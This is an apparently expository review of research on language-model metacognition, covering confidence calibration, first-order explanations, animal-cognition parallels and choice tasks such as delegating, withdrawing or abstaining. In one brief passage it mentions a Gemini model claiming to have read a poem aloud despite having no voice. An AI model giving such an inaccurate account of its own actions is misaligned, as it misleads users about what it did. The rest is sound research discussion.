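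Park and colleagues tested whether the models had merely learned a trick. The improvement carried over to three other sets of trivia questions and to a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". It also appeared in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, with smaller gains. In another test, they taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its d′type2 for the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

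Park and colleagues conclude that the model consults its own knowledge, since earlier text could not have shown which of these questions it would be able to answer. However, the model had seen half of the questions in training. If those were roughly the ones it got right, as its accuracy of 51 per cent suggests, it could have judged whether it knew an answer by how familiar the question looked. This judgement would still depend on something inside the model, but it would not require the model to check whether it could retrieve the answer.

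### Limits on an item, in a domain and as a kind of system

A model may know that it is likely to get a particular question wrong, or only that it is weak in a whole subject. AUROC doesn't distinguish between these. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about sport, getting 45 right, and 50 about science, getting 25 right. It states 90 per cent confidence on every sports question and 50 per cent on every science question. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.74, almost as high as in the worked case, but it is no better than chance at telling which of its science answers are wrong.

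Experimenters can separate knowledge of topics from knowledge of individual answers by calculating sensitivity within each subject. Cacioli did this and found that confidence was informative in every subject, but to widely varying degrees. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, confidence removed 35 per cent of the uncertainty about correctness in sport but only 14 per cent in science and technology, which was the weakest subject for all four models. A model can therefore score well overall even if its confidence is of little use in one subject. Since "science and technology" covers both easy and hard topics, some of that 14 per cent may still reflect knowledge of topics. The ESMA models' success on other trivia sets may also reflect such knowledge, because a model that has learned it is good on actors and bad on battles can use that knowledge in any quiz.

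Even true sensitivity to individual questions needn't come from self-monitoring, because a model may recognise questions that are hard for most models. Neither Servajean and Servajean nor Bhattacharyya and colleagues take a position on whether the models in their experiments monitor themselves. Experimenters have tried to settle this question by testing first-order explanations of confidence, and by having models bet on their answers or opt out of questions.

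Other limits apply to language models as a kind of system. A text model without a voice can't read a poem aloud, although the Gemini model that wrote about elephants claimed to have done so. AUROC can't measure knowledge of these limits, because a model that fails every task of a given type gives no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. An experimenter can only check whether the model predicts that it will fail, and the model could do this by recalling text about language models, some of it about older systems. For example, a model may say that language models can't do long multiplication, which may have been true of its predecessors, even though it can multiply 47 by 86 correctly.

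## First-order explanations of confidence judgements

A high AUROC or meta-d′ doesn't show what produces a model's confidence. The model might represent its own processing, but a first-order process could produce an equally high score.

### Cues that predict success

Some questions look hard because they are long, contain rare words or set several conditions. If such questions often get wrong answers, a model can do well at confidence judgements by being less confident about them, without needing any information about itself.

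Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, trained a simple classifier to predict a model's mistakes from 19 surface features of the question, such as its length and reading level. For GPT-4o, the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.63 on both a set of mathematics problems and a broad exam, the same as GPT-4o's own judgements of whether it could answer. On general-knowledge questions, however, the classifier was at chance while GPT-4o scored 0.73, so GPT-4o's confidence there must have had another source. Singh and colleagues use a similar control, based only on the input, in experiments on activations.

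A model's confidence in its answer may come from the familiarity of the names in the question. The title *Middlemarch* appears in many texts, so a model that recognises it can probably name the author. But the title is just as familiar in a question about how many copies the first edition sold, which the model may not be able to answer. Singh and colleagues cite 1997 work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which people's judgements about their own memory could come from this sort of familiarity instead of from the memory itself. Park and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by teaching a model invented facts.

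Competition between answers can also look like monitoring. Suppose a model can reply "I don't know" when asked for 47 × 86. That reply competes for probability with 4042, 4032 and every other reply. If the model gives 4042 nearly all the probability, it answers 4042. If several numbers share the probability, "I don't know" may be more probable than any of them, even though nothing in the network represents that they are competing.

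A model can also try to solve the problem in its chain of thought before judging whether it can. Its confidence then depends on how the attempt went, which anyone reading the chain of thought could also see.

### The dispute over animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued over similar explanations since the 1990s. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) distinguishes private mechanisms from public ones. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you use a private mechanism, because only you can search your memory. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you consider your training and what six-year-olds tend to ask. This mechanism is public because your friend could use the same information to judge about as well as you.

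In the first report of metacognition in an animal, published by J. David Smith and colleagues in 1995, a dolphin had to choose one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easy tone. The dolphin mostly used the third paddle for tones close to 2,100 Hz, which it often got wrong. Hampton points out that the dolphin may have been responding to the pitch, because an animal that seldom gets a reward after certain tones can learn to avoid them. To test this, an experimenter can change the stimuli and see whether the animal still declines the trials it is likely to get wrong.

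Animals also produce cues through their own behaviour. A monkey that doesn't know the answer often looks back and forth between the options, and it could learn to decline a test after hesitating for a long time. A chain of thought may contain a similar cue. When Moran and Whiting's classifier also counted features of the model's reasoning about its confidence, including words such as "maybe" and "wait", it predicted mistakes better than the model's own judgement did on three of six benchmarks. On legal questions, the classifier scored 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the model's own judgements scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

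Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, had monkeys decide whether to take a memory test before they saw the options, so they couldn't base the decision on hesitation between the options, and choosing an option didn't compete directly with declining. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* explains that a monkey could decline the test in return for a less preferred food. The monkeys declined more often after long delays, and their accuracy stayed high on the tests they chose to take. A long delay is a public cue, so the monkeys could have responded to it rather than to their memory. However, in later experiments that *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reviews, monkeys also tended to decline when nobody had shown them a picture to remember.

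Even the use of a private cue doesn't establish a second-order process. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* says that the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Jonathon Crystal proposed first-order explanations for many of these results, including Hampton's. A weak memory might make the test less attractive without the animal representing that memory as weak, much as a faint smell of food attracts an animal less than a strong one. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Carruthers and Williams argue that animals monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort, not their cognitive states as such.

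Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, reply that learned associations explain some of the field's important results poorly. By 2019, Hampton also thought that some of the monkeys' metacognition appeared to depend on introspecting private mental states. Ruling out public cues provides good evidence for privileged access, but it largely fails to answer Carruthers's objection. Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers made progress only by combining behavioural evidence with brain recordings.

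### Three models of confidence

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) express the disagreement as three mathematical models of human confidence. In each, a person sees something move left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The brain receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, and the person's choice, a, is "right" if X_act is above zero. Confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given some evidence X_conf.

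In the first-order model, X_conf and X_act are the same number. Suppose the samples are normally distributed around −1 or 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A sample of 0.5 then leads the person to choose "right" with a confidence of 73 per cent. A sample further from zero would give higher confidence.

In the post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

If the new sample is −1.5, the total is −1 and the person's confidence that they chose correctly falls to 12 per cent, so they now think the choice was a mistake.

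In the second-order model, the part of the system that rates confidence can't see X_act. It has its own sample, which is correlated with X_act to some degree, and it knows which choice the person made. From these it infers what evidence the deciding part probably had:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

Suppose the rating part's sample is zero, so it favours neither direction, and its noise is independent of the noise in the deciding part's sample. If the deciding part is right 84 per cent of the time, confidence is 84 per cent, because the choice is evidence about the direction. In the first-order model, a sample of zero would give 50 per cent confidence.

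Fleming and Daw compare the models on patterns found in experiments:

| Model | Confidence rises with clearer evidence when right and falls when wrong | Confidence can fall below 50% | Making the choice informs confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Yes | No | No |
| Post-decisional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first-order model predicts that confidence on errors falls as the motion becomes clearer, even if the system cannot detect its errors. When the motion is clear, samples rarely land on the wrong side of zero, and those that do are usually close to zero, so confidence in these errors is low.

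People often know at once that they have pressed the wrong key. This rules out the simplest first-order model, in which a person who had evidence against a choice would have chosen differently, but it doesn't rule out the post-decisional model.

Experimenters can test the post-decisional model against the second-order model by comparing confidence ratings given before and after the choice. The second-order model predicts that later ratings will better distinguish right choices from wrong ones, and will be lower overall. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw reanalysed, later ratings were more informative but not significantly lower. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports that later ratings were more informative in two further experiments, and lower in the second. Extra time to think could also make later ratings more informative, so experimenters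 have to control for it.

These tests are harder to apply to language models. A model that writes an answer and then writes "that was wrong" has done more computation in between, as in the post-decisional model. Its answer is also in the context window, where any other reader could get the same information from it. Fleming and Daw describe second-order self-evaluation as the same computation that one would use to judge another person's choice, so a system could have a second-order process in their sense without any privileged access.

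### Two models with identical confidence

Comparing models is another way to find out what their confidence is about. Suppose models A and B each answer ten questions and say beforehand whether they can answer each one.

| Question | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A's answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
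| B's answer | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A's confidence fits its own results on eight of the ten questions (all except 6 and 7) and B's results on eight (all except 5 and 8). The same is true of B's confidence. Neither model's confidence contains anything specific to that model, even though each has an AUROC of 0.79, which looks like respectable self-knowledge. Both could just be judging how hard the questions are.

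If the models knew their own particular strengths, A would say yes to questions 5 and 7 and no to 6 and 8, and B would do the reverse. Whichever model was more confident about a question would then be more likely to get it right.

A difference in confidence isn't enough by itself. Suppose B becomes more cautious and says yes only to questions 1 to 4. A is now more confident than B on questions 5 and 6, but does better on 5 and worse on 6. The models still rank the questions by difficulty the same way, and differ only in how easy a question has to be before they say yes.

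### Confidence across twenty models

Moran and Whiting made this comparison with 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama. They were looking for "individuated metacognition", which they define as a model's ability to assess its capability on a particular question without trying to answer it. The assessment must be specific to that model and go beyond any signal that models share.

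The six benchmarks covered general knowledge, a broad exam, law, two sets of mathematics problems and scientific programming, with between 421 and 1,000 questions each. The general-knowledge questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, with the passages removed. The models gave a yes-or-no judgement of whether they could answer without the passage. On all the benchmarks except law, Moran and Whiting also asked models that had succeeded with full information whether they could have succeeded without it.

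A factor analysis then estimated how many separate patterns lay behind the models' judgements. It assumed that each model answers yes or no by comparing a continuous signal with a threshold, so a cautious model and a bold one could share a signal, like A and the more cautious B. On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in confidence. The exam and the legal questions also had a dominant but weaker factor. The data on mathematics and programming didn't fit the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

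One factor also accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation in performance on SQuAD, so mostly the same questions are hard for different models, and a shared sense of difficulty could be very accurate. Across all questions, the confidence factor correlated with the performance factor at 0.59. The correlation was only 0.23 on questions that between 10 and 90 per cent of the models got right and a similar share rated as answerable. Some of this drop is expected, because removing the extremes lowers most correlations. Still, the models' shared confidence was much better at identifying questions that nearly all of them could or couldn't answer than at sorting the ones in between.

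Moran and Whiting's test for individuated metacognition compares models in pairs. For each question, it takes the differences in the two models' confidence and in their results. It then uses Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well these differences agree. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, the harder set of mathematics problems. Both are statistically distinguishable from zero but tiny.

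Even this small agreement may not reflect knowledge of particular questions. A stronger model may both say yes more often and be right more often, which makes τ positive. In the extreme case, a model that refuses every question and always says it can't answer would score very well. When the comparison included only pairs with similar overall accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH, the other set of mathematics problems.

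On MATH, the average τ was 0.072, and it didn't shrink when the models were equally accurate. Moran and Whiting found that the effect came from pairs in which only one model was trained in extended reasoning. The median τ in those pairs was 0.129, while pairs of two reasoning models or two ordinary ones showed no significant effect. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in their chain of thought and then based their answer on the result.

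Moran and Whiting count this as computation instead of self-knowledge. One detail remains puzzling, because two reasoning models that attempt the same problems could still fail on different ones and detect their own failures. Perhaps a model that reaches an answer nearly always answers yes, whether or not it is right.

The study's conclusion depends on a definition that excludes what a model learns about its ability by attempting the task. A person who tries a crossword clue before saying whether they can solve it has also learned something about their ability, but the definition would exclude this too. The definition suits researchers who want to know whether a model has a sense of its ability before it starts work, but a user may not care when the model found out whether it could do the task.

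The study also recorded only one yes or no per question, with sampling randomness turned off. A model that is 55 per cent sure and one that is 95 per cent sure may both answer yes, so the data could miss the difference between them. In the example, A might have been surer of question 5 than of question 6. Individual knowledge is also hard to detect when models differ little in what they find hard, as they did on Blandfort and Pawar's capability evaluation.

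Models' confidence judgements could agree even if each model monitored its own retrieval, because models trained on similar text probably find the same facts easy to retrieve. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that they judge from the question alone. However, such monitoring should also improve a model's judgements on questions where its retrieval differs from other models', and the pairwise test found almost no sign of that.

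### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Moran and Whiting tested models as released. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy and examined what the models had learned. Accuracy meant the probability that the original model gave the right option on a multiple-choice question about science, medicine or arithmetic. Each trained model made its prediction before answering, through a probe attached to its last layer. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

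The untrained models' verbal confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of through the models' words.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with another quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option. For a question with M options it is

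1 − H(p) / log M

where H(p) is the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities. If a model gives 97 per cent to one wrong option out of four and 1 per cent to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

On medical questions, the confidence of the trained Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The trained model was far too confident on many questions that the original model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the trained model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

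The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical ones covered new specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the models' confidence was to consistency. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

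Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call tracking accuracy "third-person", because the model learns from its record on familiar topics, as an observer could. This resembles Hampton's distinction between private and public mechanisms, but both forms also resemble first-order explanations. Knowing one's record on a topic means knowing cues to its difficulty, and consistency is high when there is little competition between answers.

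A network might also learn from the wording which questions tend to produce divided answers, without reading its own state. An experimenter could test this by training a different model to predict the first model's consistency. If the second model predicted it equally well, the signal shouldn't be called "first-person". A probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency, so the signal doesn't depend on reading the final output. However, the probe result doesn't show whether the signal comes from the question or from the model's attempt to answer it.

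### Uses of first-order confidence

A user who only wants to know which answers to check may have no reason to care whether a model's confidence judgements come from difficulty cues or from access to its own knowledge. Park and colleagues accept that difficulty cues can make a model's replies more reliable even without such access. In the example, a user who keeps only the answers for which A's reply was yes gets five right out of six, instead of six out of ten.

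The average judgement of many models may even predict a model's mistakes better than its own judgements do. Moran and Whiting compared predictions based on a model's repeated yes-or-no judgements with predictions based on the average judgement of all the models. The average did better in six of seven comparisons and practically tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 with the average and 0.62 with the model's own judgements.

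First-order confidence is less useful when a model makes the same mistake every time. Yax and colleagues argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so there may be nothing inside it that distinguishes the two. People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which human confidence about perception followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. A second-order process wouldn't necessarily help, because even a perfect reading of a firm but false belief would indicate high confidence.

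It also doesn't help a developer who wants to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. In the example, perfect routing between A and B would get eight questions right instead of six. But A's confidence matches B's on every question, so the developer can't use it to tell that questions 5 and 7 should go to A and questions 6 and 8 to B.

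## Choice tasks that test monitoring against control

Suppose a model says it is 60 per cent sure that 47 × 86 is 4042. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and passing scores zero. Answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent sure, so this model should pass. If it answers anyway, it has reported doubt without acting on it. Experimenters look for such mismatches by giving models choices that affect their score, such as whether to pass, bet or hand a question to someone else.

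Choice tasks come from research on animals, which can't state their confidence but can decline a test, as Hampton's monkeys did. Language models can state their confidence, but they may only be imitating human expressions of doubt. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore disregards what models say about themselves and examines how well they choose in unfamiliar games. A model can't copy the right choice in these games from its training text, but it can still choose as a typical respondent would.

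To choose well by introspection, a model has to assess its own answer and then use that assessment. In Nelson and Narens's framework, these steps are monitoring and control. A bad choice could come from a fault in either.

### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. A baseline test first showed which questions each model could answer. In the game that followed, the model could answer each question itself or delegate it to a fictitious teammate, and the goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The context window showed how the teammate had done on 50 earlier questions. If the teammate was right 60 per cent of the time, the model should have delegated every question it had less than a 60 per cent chance of getting right.

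A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured the correlation between a model's choices and its baseline results, controlling for the question's topic, length and other visible features. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still showed a significant correlation, but the highest was 0.3, and few models showed a significant correlation on all four sets of questions.

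Judging a model's choices against its baseline results can underrate its self-monitoring, because the model may accurately read an internal signal that is itself a poor guide to correctness. Ackerman also compared the choices with how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the options in the baseline test. The highest correlation then rose to nearly 0.5. Newer models tended to do better on both comparisons.

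Few models gained much from this ability. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 got a better team score than either it or its teammate would have got alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Models also misread the visible cues. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that predicted delegation were associated with better baseline results. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on them.

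Competition between answers could explain delegation as well as a reply of "I don't know". To test this, Ackerman had some models first decide whether to answer or delegate, and showed them the question again only if they chose to answer. The correlations shrank but mostly remained. But Ackerman didn't control for how other models did on each question. Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree on which questions are hard, which could account for part of the remaining correlation.

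A model can also do badly because it delegates too much or too little overall. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* reports earlier results from the same games, in which Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often and GPT-4.1 too rarely. Some models hesitated to delegate even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Poor monitoring can't easily explain this, because with such a teammate, it makes sense for a model to answer itself only if it is certain of its answer. Ackerman suspects that post-training gave some models a habit of answering.

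### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, reads that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version of the prompt, which stated that the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. Suppose a model changes 20 per cent of its answers with the neutral prompt and 50 per cent in the game. The rate has risen by 30 points out of a possible 80, so the model scores 0.375. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

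Ackerman considered three ways a model could change its answers without predicting its original ones. A model that guessed at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. A model that picked implausible options would seldom choose the one it had ranked second in the baseline test. A model that added noise to its choice would spread its probabilities more widely. None of these strategies explains how GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on either the science or the factual questions.

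A fourth strategy could fit the results. A model told "your answer was incorrect" can infer that the obvious answer is a trap and choose the next most likely one. It would do the same if told that someone else had got the question wrong, so an experimenter could test for this strategy by attributing the wrong answer to another model.

One of Ackerman's own findings also counts against the idea that the models simulate themselves as people do. A model that can predict its earlier answer should be best at avoiding that answer when it was clear. But all the models changed their answers more often on questions where they had been uncertain in the baseline test.

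A model that can produce an answer may still be unable to avoid giving it. When Grok 3 delegated short-answer factual questions, it sometimes volunteered what it would have answered, and this often matched its baseline answer. But in the Second Chance Game, with the same question set, it changed its answers no more often than usual.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model had to choose KEEP or WITHDRAW after each answer, and then BET or NO BET on whether the answer was right.

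The main measure is the *withdraw delta*, the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

If a model withdraws 12 of its 30 wrong answers (40 per cent) and 7 of its 70 right ones (10 per cent), its delta is +30 points. A model that withdraws 24 of the wrong answers (80 per cent) and 35 of the right ones (50 per cent) also gets +30 points, though it is far more cautious. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer gets zero.

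Cacioli describes three response profiles:

- Blanket confidence: five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95 per cent of their answers on average, and kept wrong answers about as often as right ones.
- Blanket withdrawal: DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 per cent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right.
- Selective sensitivity: eight models had an average delta of at least +15 points, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with +39.4.

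The other six models fit none of these on average. The classification is also sensitive to the thresholds, since moving them by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

Cacioli calls blanket confidence "consistent with monitoring without control". It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would also treat them alike. A third possibility is that the model detects likely errors but has no incentive to withdraw them, since the prompt in Cacioli's sample questions doesn't state any reward for withdrawing a wrong answer or any penalty for keeping one. To choose between these explanations, an experimenter needs a measure of monitoring that doesn't depend on the model's choice to keep or withdraw an answer, such as the AUROC of its answer probabilities.

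On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models gave only wrong answers, kept them all and bet on them all. They may have been as confident in these answers as in their correct answers to other questions, which would leave monitoring no sign of error to detect.

An accurate model's delta can depend on very few wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of +93 points on 88 questions about comparing magnitudes and switching between tasks. Its accuracy there was 97.7 per cent, so it got only two questions wrong and must have withdrawn both answers. If it had kept one, that delta would have been 50 points lower and its average over the five areas ten points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 right, so it had no wrong answers to withdraw and its delta there is undefined.

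Cacioli also reports that the ranking by accuracy is roughly the reverse of the ranking by withdraw delta, but the paper's correlation between accuracy and average delta is 0.16, so the two are nearly unrelated. Some models do fit the reported pattern, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 13th on accuracy but second on delta. The paper cites Cacioli's earlier study of four open models as independent support, but correcting the marking in that study undermined the inverse relationship.

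### Asking for help beforehand

In the battery's sixth area, models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint, or decline. A direct answer earned one point if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Asking for a hint reduced the possible credit to half a point, and declining earned a quarter. Cacioli compared each model's rate of direct answers with its withdraw delta in the other areas.

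| Model | Average withdraw delta | Answered directly | Score beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | 98.6% | 0.910 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 | 84.7% | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | 98.6% | 0.837 |

Cacioli concludes that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers but don't regulate what they do beforehand, whereas Haiku does both. Gemma 3 27B seems to do the opposite of Sonnet, since it answered directly only 36.1 per cent of the time but had a delta of just +10.9. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.17, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.29 to 0.57. With so few models, there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one.

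The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation for Sonnet's choices: it expected to get about nine questions in ten right, so it had little reason to ask for hints. A hint can't earn more than half a point, so answering directly is the best choice whenever a model is more than 50 per cent sure. Sonnet's score implies that it answered 71 of the 72 questions directly and got about 65 of them right. Asking for hints on exactly the six it got wrong would have raised its score only from 0.91 to about 0.95.

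The withdraw delta compares a model's behaviour on right and wrong answers, whereas the rate of direct answers only shows how often the model chooses to answer directly. Haiku asked for more hints than Sonnet, but the rate doesn't show whether Haiku asked on the questions it would have got wrong. For a fair comparison, Cacioli would also need to calculate a delta for the choice made before answering, using a separate test of which questions each model can answer unaided.

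### Scores, instructions and external routing

In *MIRROR*, a set of eight experiments on 16 models, Wang (2026) tried to find the fault by taking the decision away from the model in stages. The relevant experiment uses 597 tasks, each with two parts that need different skills, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. An earlier test had identified each model's weak subjects, mainly those in which its accuracy was below its own median. The *confident failure rate* is the share of parts in weak subjects that the model went ahead with and got wrong. Deferring or using a tool never counts as a failure.

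| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gets no extra information | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores by subject | 0.605 |
| It also gets instructions to act on those scores | 0.514 |
| Outside software routes parts according to the scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference, while instructions helped somewhat and external routing helped a lot. Wang concludes that the models are limited by control rather than monitoring.

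The result for the scores is the best evidence for that conclusion. The models received the information that good monitoring would have provided about each subject, but they didn't use it until the prompt included an instruction to do so. However, a model can't work out from its score for a whole subject which of its answers are wrong.

External routing provides much weaker evidence, because the router lowers the rate of confident failures partly by preventing the model from answering some questions. In a simulated comparison, sending every part in a weak subject elsewhere reduced the rate to zero. By definition, it would have done so whether the model had poor monitoring, poor control or neither. Park and colleagues criticise a similar inference, in which researchers treat a reduction in hallucinations as an improvement in metacognition.

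The router also removes right answers, since the models would have correctly handled 38.7 per cent of the parts it sent elsewhere. Across 11 models, the router cut the share of parts that the models handled themselves from 89.8 to 45.7 per cent, and the share they handled correctly from 32.4 to 21.0 per cent. Whether the whole system improves therefore depends on how well people or tools handle the rest. If they got half of those parts right, overall success would rise from about 37 to 47 per cent, and if they got all of them right, it would reach 72 per cent.

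Another of Wang's comparisons suggests that monitoring was also poor. When a router redirected the roughly 48 per cent of parts with the lowest confidence, confident failures in weak subjects fell by about 50 per cent. Redirecting the same share at random would have cut them by about 48 per cent. The confidence measure therefore seems to have contained little information about which answers were wrong. If so, better control would not have helped the models much.

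MIRROR's main index of self-knowledge, the "MIRROR gap", is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy when it doesn't. It can't be negative, so Wang's finding that it is positive for every model is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The gap also doesn't measure monitoring, because it doesn't compare confidence with correctness.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The average failure rate without extra information is 0.600 in the text, but the rates in the table of individual models average 0.655. The highest rate is 0.937 in the text but 1.000 in the table, for DeepSeek-V3. The number of models in the graph of the four conditions is ten in the heading and 16 in the caption. Wang's headline figure for the reduction under external routing is 76 per cent, but the reduction is 53 to 61 per cent in the analyses of different definitions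 of a weak subject. One of the experiment's three task formats had no external routing, so the averages for the first and last conditions may not cover the same tasks.

Every version of the analysis shows a large fall, so the direction of the effect is clear. But MIRROR and Cacioli's battery are both single-author preprints from April 2026, so other researchers need to repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the exact figures.

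### Changing the cost of a mistake

Changing the payoffs gives a more direct test of control. In a study unrelated to MIRROR, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, took away λ points for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer if it is at least 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of 10 points, the threshold is 91 per cent, and with 100 points it is 99 per cent.

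The models' stated confidence stayed about the same when the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points, which was correct, since the penalty doesn't make a question harder. But they also kept answering almost every question. On a very difficult exam, nine of the ten models had an average stated confidence below 91 per cent, so they should have abstained often at penalties of 10 points or more. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

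These results are better evidence of a fault in control than blanket confidence is, because Wang and colleagues measured confidence separately and changed only the payoffs. They acknowledge that stated confidence may not match the model's internal state. A model whose stated confidence is 85 per cent might be acting on an internal signal closer to certainty, and the fault would then be in its report rather than in its control.

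Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, which improved its score. GPT-5-nano's average score at high penalties, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. They take this as a sign that the confidence was useful. However, a model that never answered would have scored zero, which is better than any of the ten models did with the threshold. As with MIRROR's router, much of the improvement could come from answering less.

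Models can behave differently when the prompt gives them a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated level, which varied across prompts. They conclude that the models used their confidence to apply the rule. Perhaps models can follow a threshold more easily than they can derive one from a penalty, but the two experiments also used different models and questions.

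### What a double dissociation would require

A model that monitors well but controls badly doesn't prove that these are separate abilities, because control may just be the harder task. A double dissociation would be stronger evidence. It requires one change that affects monitoring but not control, and another that affects control but not monitoring:

| Change | How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | Confidence at which the model starts to answer |
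|---|---|---|
| Make the confidence signal less reliable | Falls | Stays the same |
| Raise the penalty for mistakes | Stays the same | Rises |

To fill in such a table, experimenters would have to measure confidence without offering a way out of answering. Kumaran and colleagues did this by first giving the models 1,000 four-option questions with no option to abstain, and recording the probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and modelled the choice as

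P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The size of β_C shows how closely abstention follows confidence once difficulty is held constant. The model also gives the threshold, the confidence at which abstaining and answering are equally likely. With difficulty left out, this is −β₀/β_C. A low threshold and a weak link between confidence and choice can both produce a model that keeps nearly every answer, and this method can tell them apart.

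A choice task works only if the model sometimes abstains. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on just 4 per cent of the questions, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Cacioli's five models with blanket confidence would pose the same problem, and an experimenter would have to raise the stakes until they began to withdraw some answers. If they never did, the experimenter could conclude that control had failed but could learn nothing about monitoring. The model must also make enough mistakes to estimate both measures, and Sonnet's two are too few.

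The test also needs interventions, because differences between models could have many causes. Kumaran and colleagues added a vector for high or low confidence to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less with the high-confidence vector and more with the low-confidence one. They attribute most of this effect to changes in confidence rather than in how the model uses confidence to decide whether to abstain. But they built the vectors by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was slight, so the vectors may contain an inclination to abstain as well as confidence.

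A cleaner experiment would derive the vector from questions with no option to abstain, then check that the vector changes confidence without changing the threshold. It would also have the same models answer the same questions under several penalties, and measure their confidence separately each time. A fair test of external routing would include a comparison router that sends away the same share of questions at random, and would count the right answers lost.

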